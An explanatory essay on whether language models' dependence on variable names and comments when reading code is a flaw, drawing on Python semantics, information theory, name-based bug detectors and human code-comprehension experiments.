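# Names and comments in code: whether language models' reliance on them is a flaw or a rational use of evidence

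## What names and comments do in a program

Computers run programs, and people read them to correct them, extend them or build on them. Some parts of a program exist mainly for these human readers. An identifier is a name that the programmer chooses for a variable, parameter, function or class (a bundle of data together with the functions that work on it). A comment is text for human readers that the computer ignores. A docstring is a comment attached to a function or class, usually to explain its purpose.

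To test how well large language models understand programs, researchers change the names in a program or delete its comments, then ask the same questions again. The models tend to answer less well, even though the program still does the same thing. Whether this is a flaw in the models depends on what names and comments contribute to a program. A function short enough to check by hand is a good place to start.

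### One function under three names

These two lines are in Python, a widely used programming language:

```python
def count_odds(nums):
    return sum(x % 2 for x in nums)
```

The word `def` introduces a function named `count_odds` with one parameter, `nums`, which holds the input. The second line takes the numbers in `nums` one at a time and labels the current one `x`. The expression `x % 2` gives the remainder after dividing `x` by 2, which is 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one. `sum` then adds up the remainders. For the list [1, 2, 3, 5], the remainders are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the function returns 3.

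If the programmer had named the function `f` or `count_evens` and typed the same second line, it would still return 3. All three versions have the same behaviour, which is the outputs and effects a program produces for each input. Intent is what the programmer meant the program to do, and behaviour may not match it.

The function returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 5] whatever its name, and a reader can work that out from the second line alone. The name can also be evidence of what the function is for. If it is called `count_odds`, the name and the second line support the same answer. If it is called `f`, the reader has only the second line, which is enough here because adding up remainders is a familiar way to count odd numbers. If it is called `count_evens`, the name suggests that the function is meant to count even numbers, but the calculation counts odd ones.

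A program's behaviour alone cannot show whether it is wrong, because a mistake is a difference between what the program does and what somebody wanted it to do. Suppose a function named `count_evens` returns 3 for the list [1, 2, 3, 5], which contains one even number and three odd numbers. If the programmer wanted to count even numbers, the function has a bug and should return 1. If the programmer wanted to count odd numbers and typed the wrong name, the calculation is fine and the name needs correcting. A reader who sees the same function named `f`, with no other information, has no standard for judging whether it is correct.

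### Renaming without changing behaviour

Python's grammar ignores comments, according to the *Lexical analysis* chapter of the Python documentation, except that a comment in the first two lines of a file can set the character encoding Python uses to read it. Python stores a docstring's text alongside the function, and a program can print it, but deleting the docstring doesn't change what the function itself computes.

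Python processes identifiers, but mostly as arbitrary labels. The tutorial in the Python documentation defines a function `fib` that prints Fibonacci numbers, then gives it a second name with the line `f = fib`. Calling `f(100)` also prints Fibonacci numbers. The program's behaviour depends on which occurrences of a name refer to the same thing, so it stays the same under consistent renaming, which replaces an identifier everywhere it refers to that thing.

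Whoever renames the parameter `nums` starts where the program introduces it, in the brackets after `count_odds`, and finds every later occurrence that refers to the same parameter. A text search isn't enough, because another function in the file may have its own `nums`. Python resolves such cases by scope. A name refers to whatever the nearest enclosing block of code has attached to it, as the Python documentation's *Execution model* chapter explains. The person renaming then picks a new name that nothing else in scope already uses and replaces all the occurrences together. With `var1` for `nums` and `var2` for `x`, the second line becomes `return sum(var2 % 2 for var2 in var1)`, and the result is still 3. If one occurrence is missed, Python usually stops with an error. It may instead use an unrelated variable with the old name from elsewhere in the file, which is worse because there is no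 warning.

The new name has to be unused because two variables that share a name become one variable. The same function written out as a loop shows the damage:

```python
def count_odds(nums):
    total = 0
    for x in nums:
        total = total + x % 2
    return total
```

Renaming both `total` and `x` to `v` makes each pass through the loop overwrite the running count with the next number in the list. On [1, 2, 3, 5], the last pass sets `v` to 5 and adds the remainder 1, so the function returns 6.

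### Names that affect behaviour

Carelessly changing some names changes what the program does. For example, a function's caller can pass a keyword argument by writing the parameter's name in the call, as in `count_odds(nums=[1, 2, 3, 5])`. If a programmer renames `nums` to `var1` inside the function but overlooks this call in another file, the call fails because the function no longer has a parameter called `nums`. To prevent this, the Python documentation recommends that authors of shared code make parameters positional-only, which stops callers from using the names.

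A program can also look something up by name while it runs. Real Python's *getattr()* page has the example `getattr(jane, "name")`, which fetches the data in the object `jane` whose name matches the quoted text. If a programmer renames the data but not the quoted text, the lookup fails. If the code supplies a default value for missing data, the program continues with that value and shows no error.

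Renaming can also affect saved data. According to the Python documentation's *dataclasses* page, the function `asdict` turns a point with the fields `x` = 10 and `y` = 20 into the record `{'x': 10, 'y': 20}`. Renaming the field `x` to `var1` puts `'var1'` in the record and in any file the program writes from it. Pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, saves a function as its name and its module's name, without its code, so loading fails if the module no longer contains that name, according to the Python documentation's *What can be pickled and unpickled?* page.

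The two-line example already includes the last case. `sum` is a function defined elsewhere, and Python uses the name to find it. If `sum` is replaced with `var3`, Python finds no function. If it is replaced with `max`, which returns the largest value, `count_odds` returns 1 for [1, 2, 3, 5]. The same applies to every function a program uses from a library, unless the function is also renamed in the library.

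An experimenter who wants to vary only the names must either leave such names alone or change them both where they are defined and where they are used, then run the program to check that it still works. In *When Names Disappear*, a study of how renaming affects language models, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) use a renaming tool that avoids collisions between names, and they check that the renamed programs still execute correctly.

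### Two channels in one text

*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes code as having two channels of communication. The algorithmic channel specifies what the computer executes. The natural-language channel, mainly identifiers and comments, explains the purpose and context of that execution. Programmers read both channels, but the computer processes only the algorithmic one. The paper gives the example of a function correctly named `quicksort`, after a standard sorting method. A reader who trusts the name can tell at a glance what the function does, without slowly tracing the algorithm in their head.

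The theory describes this in terms of probability, where *l* is the text of a program and *m* is a possible meaning. For a machine with a given compiler and platform, one meaning has probability 1. Human readers avoid computing every statement if they can and guess from cues instead, so for them the probability *p*(*m* | *l*) is spread over several meanings. Names and comments are cues. Familiar ways of arranging the code are cues too, so the algorithmic channel also helps people guess. Strange variable names or an eccentric choice of code make a reader less likely to arrive at the meaning the writer had in mind. In the example, `count_odds` puts nearly all the probability on one intent, while `count_evens` divides it between two.

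The "constraints" in the theory's name are constraints on the writer. Programmers know that they or their colleagues will have to read the code later, so they choose structure and names together, and they settle on a few conventional texts out of the many that would express a given meaning. This makes names and code informative about each other.

Names and comments can misdescribe code, because programmers change a function and forget the comment above it, or misunderstand their own code when they name it. Casalnuovo and colleagues regard a mismatch between the two channels as a strong sign of confusing or defective code. In *Dual Channel Software Engineering*, Barr gives the example of a program that prints the value of an identifier named `secret`. Python allows this, but the name is a good reason to investigate. Barr (2022) remarks in *Dual Channel Constraints and Natural Type Inference*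 that most research assumes the two channels agree, and `count_evens` is a small example of what happens when they do not.

### The predictability of code

The 2020 paper is a four-page proposal that reports no new experiment. It tries to explain an older finding, that the code people write is surprisingly easy to predict. *On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) established this with language models far simpler than today's. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, the words and symbols that make up a text. The 2012 paper used n-gram models, which estimate the next token from the few before it by counting how often each continuation occurs in a training collection. For instance, both a programmer and an n-gram model can usually predict that `;i++){` will follow `for(i=0;i<10`.

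Their measure of predictability was cross-entropy, the average surprise per token. For a text of *n* tokens *a*₁ … *a*ₙ it is

H = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. The unit is the bit. A score of 2 bits means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens, and 8 bits corresponds to 256. Hindle and colleagues trained models on nine tenths of a collection and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times. English prose came out at just under 8 bits per token with the longest contexts they tried. The code of ten Java projects came out much lower, in some cases under 2. They had removed the comments first, so the result concerns code and its identifiers.

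Java has a stricter grammar than English, which might have explained the whole difference. To check, the researchers trained a model on each project and tested it on the other nine. If grammar explained everything, each model should have predicted the other projects as well as its own, but none did. Each project has its own vocabulary and habits, such as recurring patterns of method calls. The experiment does not separate the effect of names from that of habits. Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, later found that small graphs of a program's structure repeat even more than its sequences of tokens do, so a good part of the regularity lies outside the wording.

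Names are useful to a system that learns by predicting text. In a large collection of programs, a function whose name begins with `count_odd` very often contains `% 2` or something equivalent. A model that learns this connection is better at predicting a function's body from its name, and its name from its body.

### How researchers test models, and where they disagree

Four tasks recur in the experiments. In output prediction, a model states what a program returns for a given input without running it. Le and colleagues show the model a Python class and a short test that calls it, with the expected result blanked out, and ask it to simulate the program step by step and fill in the blank. The answer is easy to check by running the program.

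In summarization, the model describes code in ordinary language. Many wordings can be right, so Le and colleagues have another language model grade each summary from 1 to 5 against a reference. To match code to a description, the model takes a sentence such as "count the odd numbers in a list" and picks the function that fits from a collection. In completion, the model continues a program from its beginning, which may be half a line or a function's name and docstring. When given a name and docstring, the model writes the body and the researchers run it against tests.

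Names matter differently in each task. In output prediction, the first question asked about `count_odds`, no consistent renaming changes the right answer. Summarization and matching are largely about what a function is intended to do. In completion from a name and a docstring, those words are the only specification of what the code should do.

A robustness test changes a program in ways that should not alter the right answer and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. Tests of names usually replace them with neutral or misleading ones. Neutral names, such as `var1` or `f`, give no hint of purpose. Misleading names suggest something the code does not do, such as `count_evens` for a function that does not count even numbers. A reader's reliance on names or comments is the degree to which the reader's answers change when the names or comments change and the code does not.

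Language models rely on names and comments, and researchers disagree about what this means. Some, including Le and colleagues, hold that a model that understood a program would give stable answers as long as the program's behaviour stayed the same. On this view, a large drop in performance when only the names or comments change shows that the model is relying on familiar words instead of reasoning about the code. Others reply that names carry real information, that human programmers rely on them too, and that any sensible reader will do worse after losing good evidence or receiving false evidence.

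## When names add information that the code lacks

Whether a model should use a name depends on what the researchers asked, because the same name can be worthless for answering one question about a program and the only useful evidence for another. Researchers can use information theory to measure how much the name adds.

### Three questions about `count_odds`

Let *C* be the code after a researcher has deleted the comments and given neutral names to everything the programmer named. Let *N* be the original names and comments, and *Y* the right answer to some question. (`sum` stays in *C*, because Python needs it.) The amount that *N* adds is the conditional mutual information

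I(Y; N | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, N)

*H* is entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer in bits. H(Y | C) is the uncertainty left for a reader who has the stripped code and can work out everything that follows from it. H(Y | C, N) is the uncertainty left when that reader also sees the names. The difference is how much information the names add, averaged over many programs.

The stripped code of `count_odds` fully determines that it returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 5], so H(Y | C) is zero. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so the names add no information about the result. The same is true of any self-contained, deterministic program, however long.

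The code does not fully determine what the function is for. Suppose that nine in ten programmers who typed its second line wanted to count odd numbers, and one in ten wanted to count even numbers and made a mistake. The stripped code then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the purpose. If names always match what the programmer wanted, they remove all of that uncertainty. If one name in twenty is wrong, they remove about 0.30 bits. Names can add far more information when the code fits many purposes. A function that multiplies two numbers might compute an area, an invoice total or a distance, and if there are eight equally likely purposes, a reliable name provides 3 bits.

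Names also help a reader judge whether code is wrong, because that depends on the code's purpose. With the same made-up figures, a reader who sees only the stripped function should think a bug 10% likely. If the reader then learns that the function is named `count_evens`, the probability of a bug rises to 68%, and the remaining 32% is the probability that the name is wrong.

Summarization and matching fall between these cases, because a description can cover both the calculation, which the code determines, and the purpose, which it often doesn't. When a model completes code from a name and docstring, *C* is nearly empty, so almost all the information comes from the name and docstring.

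### Bugs that the code alone does not show

Code contains some evidence of what it was meant to do. Crashes are almost always unintended, and if two parts of a program apply different versions of the same rule, at least one is probably wrong. But a bug is hard to see in the code when the program runs without crashing and does the wrong thing consistently.

Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, looked for such bugs in 25 applications that AI coding agents had built from written requirements. They used property-based testing, in which a tester states a rule that should always hold and software checks it on many generated inputs. One AI agent wrote its rules from the requirements before reading the code, while another was given only the code. A third model, which was not told which agent had written each test, judged the failures and merged duplicates, leaving 169 candidate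 bugs. Both agents found 70 of these, only the agent with the requirements found 56, and only the agent without them found 43.

One application resembled GitHub, where programmers store and share code. When two people saved changes to the same branch at once, it reported both changes as saved but kept only one. This was a bug because the requirements made the history append-only. The agent without the requirements had tested the guarantees about simultaneous use in the code's documentation, but the faulty function had no docstring and therefore no guarantee to test.

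The requirements for a chat application let a member with the right permission remove someone of equal rank. The programmers' agent had written this rule twice, once for displaying the "kick" button and once for the removal itself, and the two versions were inconsistent. Both testing agents noticed the inconsistency, but the one that had only the code proposed changing the correct version.

The two agents had different instructions as well as different documents, so Shukla and colleagues can't say how much of the gap comes from the requirements. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*. Models wrote small Python functions from a short task description, and another model wrote tests for them. When the tester also received the full specification as a plain paragraph, it caught 27 of 30 faulty functions. When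 it received only the short description and an instruction to plan its tests, it caught 2. The specification made no difference on tasks where the description already determined the right behaviour and the difficulty lay in the algorithm. This fits the formula, because text adds nothing when the reader already has its content. A docstring or a name is a much shorter statement of intent than a specification, but it can also supply information that the code lacks.

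### Searching for clashes between names and code

Several tools find bugs by looking for places where the names and the code are inconsistent. At Google, a programmer called a function as `getUser(userId, companyId)`, although it takes the company's identifier first. Both identifiers are text, so the call was valid Java, and only the names show the mistake.

*Detecting Argument Selection Defects* (Rice, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2017) describes a checker for this kind of error. It compares the spelling of each argument, the value a caller passes in, with the name of the parameter it fills, and warns if the arguments would match much better in another order. On 210 million lines of Java, it found 459 real defects and raised 78 false alarms. A looser setting found 2,060 defects and raised 1,207 false alarms. Most of the defects were mild. Across all settings, 71% involved parameters with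 "expected" or "actual" in their names, typically in automated tests, where a swap garbles the error message.

Neutral names are useless to such a tool, so Rice and colleagues made it skip one- and two-letter names, `arg1`, and even `key` and `value`. On Google's own code, 87% of its warnings were right, compared with 73% on outside code. Google's style guide discourages vague names such as `temp` and `data`, which may explain part of the difference.

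Comparing spellings misses names that mean the same thing but look different, such as `length` and `count`. *DeepBugs* (Pradel and Sen, 2018) represents each name as a list of numbers learned from the code around it, so that names with similar uses get similar numbers. Pradel and Sen planted mistakes in copies of real JavaScript code and trained a small neural network to tell the originals from the faulty copies. One detector built this way looked for swapped arguments, and two looked for errors in expressions such as `a < b`. Pradel and Sen inspected each detector's 50 strongest warnings on code not used in training. Of the 150 warnings, 95 were bugs, 7 were poor but working code, and 48 were false alarms.

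One of the bugs resembles `count_odds`. A comment inside a loop explained that every second item should be treated differently, but the programmer had typed `2%i==0` instead of `i%2==0`. The typed version is true only when `i` is 1 or 2. JavaScript runs both versions without an error, but `i` is the usual name for a loop counter, and people rarely divide 2 by a counter. The false alarms came mainly from correct code with unusual names, such as a number called `each`.

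DeepBugs works best when it has the parameter names from the function's definition. Das, Aman and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Argument-Swap Bugs Using Context-Enhanced Code Representations*, found that in 1,000 popular Python projects, 89% of the calls they studied had the definition in a different file. Their tool, BugProbe, instead uses the text around the call and the earlier uses of each argument. They tested it on the code before and after programmers corrected 55 real swaps, and it classified 80.9% of these versions correctly. Their Python version of DeepBugs classified 53.6% correctly, which is close to guessing. It had scored 81.8% on planted swaps, so real mistakes are evidently harder to find than artificial ones.

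Comments can state rules too long to fit in a name. In *iComment*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007) extracted 1,832 rules from comments in Linux and three other large programs. The rules governed calls between functions and the use of locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The researchers checked the code against these rules and found 60 conflicts, of which they judged 33 to be bugs and 27 to be bad comments. Developers had confirmed 19 of the 60 by publication.

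Two of the confirmed clashes look almost identical. A comment in Linux required callers of `reset_hardware` to hold a lock, but one caller didn't, and the developers fixed the code. A comment in Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser, required callers of `ConvertToSID` to hold a lock, but one caller released the lock before the call. The Mozilla developers replied that the comment was out of date. As with `count_evens`, the clash alone doesn't show which side is wrong.

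*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write both tests and a new version of a function from the function's documentation. It reports a clash between the documentation and the existing code only if the existing code fails a test that the new code passes, and the new code fails nothing that the existing code passes. Kiecker and colleagues tried it on 71 Java functions whose documentation was wrong and on the 71 corrected versions. Its reports were right 88% of the time, but it found only 21% of the errors. When they made nine in ten of the functions consistent with their documentation, which is closer to real projects, 39% of its reports were right. It also found 13 previously unknown clashes in other projects, 10 of which developers have since fixed.

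*DocPrism* (2025) estimates that at least 11% of code-documentation pairs across four programming languages contain such errors. That is more than twice the one-in-twenty rate assumed for names above, so a reader who treats documentation as always correct will often be wrong.

Names can mislead even when nobody has made a mistake. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent test Python packages against the behavior their code and documentation appeared to specify. They judged 56% of a sample of 50 bug reports valid. One false report said that `LookupDict`, a class built on Python's dictionary type, did not behave like a dictionary, but a maintainer had explained three years earlier that it was not meant to.

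### Facts that appear only in the text

Some facts about a program, such as the units of its numbers, don't appear in its calculations. JavaScript's `setTimeout(fn, 100)` runs a function after 100 milliseconds, but nothing in the call states the unit. A programmer who thinks it is seconds will write code that runs without errors but waits a thousandth of the intended time. Naming the variable `delay_ms` makes the mistake visible. Names can also distinguish kinds of data that the computer treats alike. Barr gives the example of passwords and web addresses, which a program may store as the same text type, so that only their names distinguish them.

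Programmers often state assumptions about inputs only in comments, or not at all. Given the list [2.5], `count_odds` returns 0.5, which can't be a count. If a comment limits `nums` to whole numbers, whoever passed in 2.5 made the mistake. Without such a comment, a reader can't tell whether the function should have handled 2.5. Similarly, a comment in Linux forbids calling `free_irq` while the processor is handling an interrupt, a signal that makes it pause its current work. Tan and colleagues considered this rule hard to infer from the code, even with advanced techniques.

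Text can also explain why a programmer did something that looks wrong. A programmer rotating an image by 90 degrees deliberately passes the height where a function expects the width. Rice and colleagues therefore had their checker ignore apparent argument swaps inside functions with words like "rotate", "flip" or "transpose" in their names. A line of code that is probably correct in a function called `rotate` would probably be a bug in one called `resize`.

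The behaviour of functions defined elsewhere matters most for tests of models, because it makes names useful again for predicting output. Suppose a file contains the line `return price * tax_rate(country)` and `tax_rate` is defined in another file. The visible code does not determine what the line returns, and the function's name is the best available evidence. A researcher who renames the function `f7` without supplying the definition removes information the model needs. The result of exactly zero holds for self-contained test programs, but the figure from Das and colleagues suggests that a single file from a real project is usually not self-contained.

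### Readers with limited time

The formula assumes a reader who can work out everything that follows from the code. People and models can't, so a name can be useful to them even when it is redundant. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepting an enemy's encrypted messages. In the standard theory, an encrypted message is as informative about the enemy's plans as the original, because unlimited computation would decrypt it, but someone who can't break the cipher learns almost nothing from it.

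Their definition adds the reader's limits to the formula. Let *V* be the set of prediction methods that a reader is able to use. Each method *f* takes some evidence *x* and assigns a probability to every possible answer *y*. The uncertainty left for this reader is

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any method f in V achieves

The uncertainty is the reader's surprise at the right answer, averaged over the cases the reader might meet. Usable information is how much this uncertainty falls when the reader receives *X*. It equals ordinary mutual information if *V* contains every possible method. When *V* is more limited, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does, whereas in the standard theory processing a message never makes it more informative.

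What a name adds to code is the conditional version, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as the information usable beyond another variable:

I_V(N → Y | C) = H_V(Y | C) − H_V(Y | C, N)

Suppose a reader has to predict what an eighty-line function called `sort_ascending` returns for a list of forty numbers. With unlimited time, the reader could trace every comparison, and the name would add nothing. But suppose the reader has only one minute, which is too short to finish the trace, and without the name can give the correct list a probability of 1 in 8 at best. That leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. With the name, the reader can simply sort the numbers. If that raises the probability to 1 in 2, only 1 bit remains, so the name has supplied 2 bits of usable information, even though the code already determines the output.

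Automatic tools have limited time too. Casalnuovo and colleagues suggest using names to decide where to spend it. For example, a tool could warn when a variable with "unique" in its name might refer to several objects.

A model that predicts a long program's output less accurately without the names may be behaving as any reader with limited computation would. This explanation is much weaker for a two-line function and a short list, where the whole calculation takes a few steps. Usable information describes the best method within the reader's limits. Xu and colleagues require that the reader always be able to ignore extra evidence, so in their theory it never has negative value, but a real reader may trust names too much and do worse with them than without.

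### What Rice's theorem rules out

A more drastic argument for relying on names is that no general method can work out what programs do. It rests on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "returns the number of odd numbers in its input", no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

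The proof turns such a procedure into a solution to a problem known to have none. Pick any program and any data for it, and write this function:

```python
def f(nums):
    simulate(program, data)
    return sum(x % 2 for x in nums)
```

If the simulated run finishes, `f` then counts odd numbers; otherwise, `f` never returns. So a procedure that could always tell whether a function counts odd numbers could also tell whether any given run finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

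The theorem applies only to a single method that must work for all programs. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular function, such as `count_odds`, counts odd whole numbers correctly, and it allows tools that return "don't know" in hard cases. Names don't remove this limit, because a programmer can give any name to any function, so a procedure that uses names will still be wrong about some programs.

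The theorem does not rule out output prediction. If a run finishes, a reader can find its result by following the program step by step. When a test's answer key comes from running the program, every run has already finished. A run may have more steps than a person or a model can manage, but that difficulty comes from the reader's limited time and accuracy, and it grows with the length of the run.

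## How human programmers use names, and how models compare

People also have limited time and make mistakes when they trace a program, and since the 1980s researchers have studied how they use names to cope. Their experiments show how readers who can understand programs rely on names, which provides a baseline for the results on language models.

### Guessing first, then checking

In the early 1980s, Ruven Brooks proposed that programmers understand a program by guessing what it does and then looking for evidence in the code. Someone reading a payroll program, for example, expects a tax calculation and looks for it. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this top-down reading with bottom-up reading, in which a programmer combines individual statements into larger ideas. Bottom-up reading is slower, but it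 works on code that gives the reader nothing to guess from.

Top-down readers look for evidence that researchers call "beacons". A beacon is a piece of code that reveals more about a program's purpose than its immediate job would suggest. The usual example, which Susan Wiedenbeck studied, is a swap of two items in a list, because such swaps are common in programs that sort lists. Names can be beacons too. In `count_odds`, the function's name and the expression `x % 2` both suggest that it counts odd numbers.

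Beacons work because programmers follow conventions, and experienced readers expect them to. Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich tested this in 1984 with programs that broke conventions, such as the rule that a variable's name should reflect its function. Experienced programmers did much worse on these programs and lost most of their advantage over novices. One test was a program with a gap in it, which looks roughly like this in Python:

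```python
max = 1000000
for x in nums:
    if x ___ max:
        max = x
```

Participants had to fill the gap with `<` or `>`. With `<`, the loop finds the smallest number, which fits the large starting value. With `>`, it looks for the largest, which fits the name, but then the starting value is a mistake because the loop ignores every number below a million. Soloway and Ehrlich counted `<` as correct.

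Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, objects that this variable's name contradicts the code rather than merely failing to describe its function, and that the only clue to the contradiction is an inconspicuous starting value. Participants were also completing an unfinished program, so they had to work out what its author intended. Someone who chose `>` may have thought that programmers mistype a starting value more often than they misname the main variable, so a "wrong" answer is weak evidence of careless reading.

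### Words, abbreviations and single letters

Later experiments mostly measured how quickly people understand a program. For *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (2017), Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt asked 72 professional programmers to find one mistake in each of six short C# functions. Three functions ran but did the wrong thing, and three had a syntax error, such as a missing semicolon. For each kind of mistake, every programmer saw one function with full words as names, one with three-letter abbreviations and one with single letters.

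One function was supposed to join two lists of the same length, but it put each item from the second list at position `index + 1` instead of `index + length`. In the version with single-letter names, the mistake was `f + 1` instead of `f + d`.

With full words, the programmers found 0.78 mistakes in behaviour per minute, compared with 0.65 for abbreviations and 0.66 for letters, so they were about 19% faster with words. The average difference in a person's speed was 0.32 times the standard deviation of those differences (the effect size). If the differences follow a bell curve, about 63% of people are faster with full words. Names made no significant difference to finding syntax errors, which a reader can spot without knowing what the program is for.

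Comments above every function described its purpose and, in the versions with letters and abbreviations, listed what each short name stood for. The full words therefore added no information, but they helped because readers didn't have to look up or remember what the names meant. Programmers spent more time reading the comments when the names were short, so comments can stand in for good names but take longer to use.

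The experiment measured speed and provides little evidence about whether bad names cause people to miss mistakes altogether. Hofmeister and colleagues excluded anyone who failed to find a mistake in three attempts or took more than ten minutes over one. After these and other exclusions, they kept 72 of the 135 people who finished. Feitelson also criticizes the abbreviations. In the function that joined two lists, the name of one list of numbers was shortened from `start` to `str`, which programmers usually read as "string", a piece of text. Some of the abbreviations were misleading, which may be why they were no better than letters.

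Schankin and colleagues compared single-word names in Java, such as `input`, with longer, more descriptive ones, such as `notConverted`. Their 88 participants, students and professional developers, found mistakes in the code's behaviour about 14% faster with the longer names. The overall effect was small (effect size 0.27) and only just statistically significant. Among the 43 people with at least seven years of programming experience, the average time fell from 208 seconds to 160, an effect size of 0.52. The less experienced half improved only from 238 seconds to 226, which could easily be chance.

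This fits the theory of top-down reading, because a descriptive name helps most when the reader already knows the idea it refers to. But Schankin and colleagues analysed the two groups separately and did not test whether the effect differed between them, so the role of experience is uncertain.

Other experiments found no effect. For *Meaningful Identifier Names* (2017), Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues gave 56 students a page-long Java function and asked them to correct its behaviour. With full names, 11 of 17 students succeeded. When the parameters and the most important list had single-letter names, 18 of 21 succeeded. The difference favours the letters but could be due to chance. The students then had to work out the purpose of a short C function, and 7 of 26 succeeded with full names, compared with 8 of 28 with letters. Even so, in every side-by-side comparison of two versions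 of a function, at least 71% of the students preferred the longer names.

This result doesn't show that names don't matter. The instructions explained what the Java function was for, so students didn't need the names to find out. The C function was too hard for most students whatever names it used. The single-letter names also kept some of the original meaning, because `d` stood for `data` and `c` for `count`. In a survey by the same researchers, programmers strongly associated `s` with a string and `i` with the position in a loop. Beniamini and colleagues say only that they failed to show a difference. They also point to an earlier experiment by Dawn Lawrie and colleagues, in which names made a significant difference in only 3 of 12 functions.

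The difficulty of the code may explain part of this variation. Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021), in *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, showed 113 people six mathematical functions in Python, all called `foo`, and asked for a better name for each. Some people saw the calculation as one long expression. Others saw it split into steps, with each result stored in a variable that had either a meaningful name or a neutral one such as `tmp1`.

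For a function that sorted a list, 95% of the people who saw the single expression gave a suitable name, and splitting it into well-named steps made almost no difference. The hardest function checked whether a triangle has a right angle. Only 31% understood it as a single expression, but 73% did with well-named steps. Part of that gain came from the splitting, because people also did better when the steps had neutral names. For two other functions, people were somewhat less accurate with neutrally named steps than with the single expression, and most accurate with well-named steps.

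### When the original names mislead

All these experiments treat the original names as good, and a 2017 experiment shows why that is risky. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers at one company to read six Java methods (functions that belong to a class) from popular libraries and explain what each one was for. The researchers replaced every method's name with `xxx` so that only the variable names could help.

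For each method, some of the developers saw the original variable names from the start, and the others began with `a`, `b`, `c` and so on. When those others had an answer, or after ten minutes, the researchers showed them the names of either the parameters or the variables inside the method, and later the rest. The researchers timed each developer from the start until they gave a correct explanation. Because the developers who began with letters were shown the names in stages, their times probably underestimate how long people would need with no names at all.

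The original names helped a great deal in three methods. Developers needed 2 to 7 minutes with the original names for a method that finds the first occurrence of any of several strings, compared with 12.5 to 22 minutes when they started with letters instead. The difference was also statistically significant for a method that reverses part of a list and one that extracts the text between two markers.

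The list-reversing method shows how a name can help even when the code contains the same information. Its range excludes the end position, as a `- 1` in the code indicates. Every developer who began with letters as variable names missed this until the name `endIndexExclusive` appeared. One said that he had seen the `- 1` from the start but hadn't treated it correctly.

In the other three methods, the original names gave no significant advantage, and in two of them they seem to have done harm. The method `replaceChars` takes a text and replaces each character in one set with its counterpart in another, so if `a` becomes `x` and `b` becomes `y`, the word "bad" turns into "yxd". The parameter names `searchChars` and `replaceChars` led three of the four developers who saw them from the start to think that the method replaces one piece of text with another. Such a method would leave "bad" unchanged,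 because "bad" doesn't contain "ab". One of the three corrected himself after reading the code more closely, but the other two kept the wrong answer.

The sixth method shortens a text by replacing its middle. It has a variable called `targetSting`, a misspelling of "target string". The name suggests text, but the variable holds a number. One developer who saw the original names gave up after 21 minutes, and another gave a wrong explanation.

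All the developers who first saw the code with letters in place of names explained both methods correctly. By the end of the session they could also see the misleading names, but only after studying the code without them. Avidan and Feitelson remark that an intuition about a method is hard to change, even when other beacons contradict it. A misleading name may therefore do the most harm when the reader sees it before studying the code.

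The experiment shows that competent programmers can misunderstand code that their colleagues understand when its names are meaningless. The groups were too small to show how often names mislead professionals. The results also don't show that half of all production code has bad names, although the researchers had picked the methods without noticing the problem. The developers had to say what each method was for, and names are legitimate evidence for that question.

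### Predicting outputs under changed names

Output prediction is a stricter test, because the code alone determines the answer. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (March 2026) tested 50 undergraduate computer science students on 20 functions of fewer than 15 lines, half in Python and half in JavaScript. Each student had 75 minutes to answer 12 questions with pencil and paper. Each function had five versions, and no student saw the same function twice.

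Three versions differed only in their names. The students gave the right output for 40.5% of the questions with original variable names (53 of 131), 38.7% with neutral names (41 of 106) and 38.0% with misleading names (46 of 121). The other two versions, with and without neutral names, changed the order in which the program's steps appear on the page. Accuracy was lower on these, at 34.1% and 31.1%.

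The overall differences in accuracy between the three sets of names are too small to mean much. A rough 95% interval for the change from original to misleading names, calculated from the counts, runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 10. The overall average also combines opposite results in the two languages. In JavaScript, accuracy fell from 43% with original names to 21% with neutral names and 26% with misleading ones. In Python, it rose from 38% with original names to 53% with neutral names and 50% with misleading ones.

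Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged students to guess. For example, one Python function splits a sentence into a list of words. Students who saw the original names got the words right but forgot that the output was a list, and students who saw `var_bc5a` in place of `letter` did better. This explanation is plausible, but the study used only ten functions per language, so one or two unusual ones could produce this pattern. The researchers also used different renaming tools for the two languages.

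The names had a clearer effect on time than on overall accuracy, which hardly changed. Students took about 140 seconds on average with the original names and about a minute longer, or roughly 40%, with any of the neutral or misleading versions.

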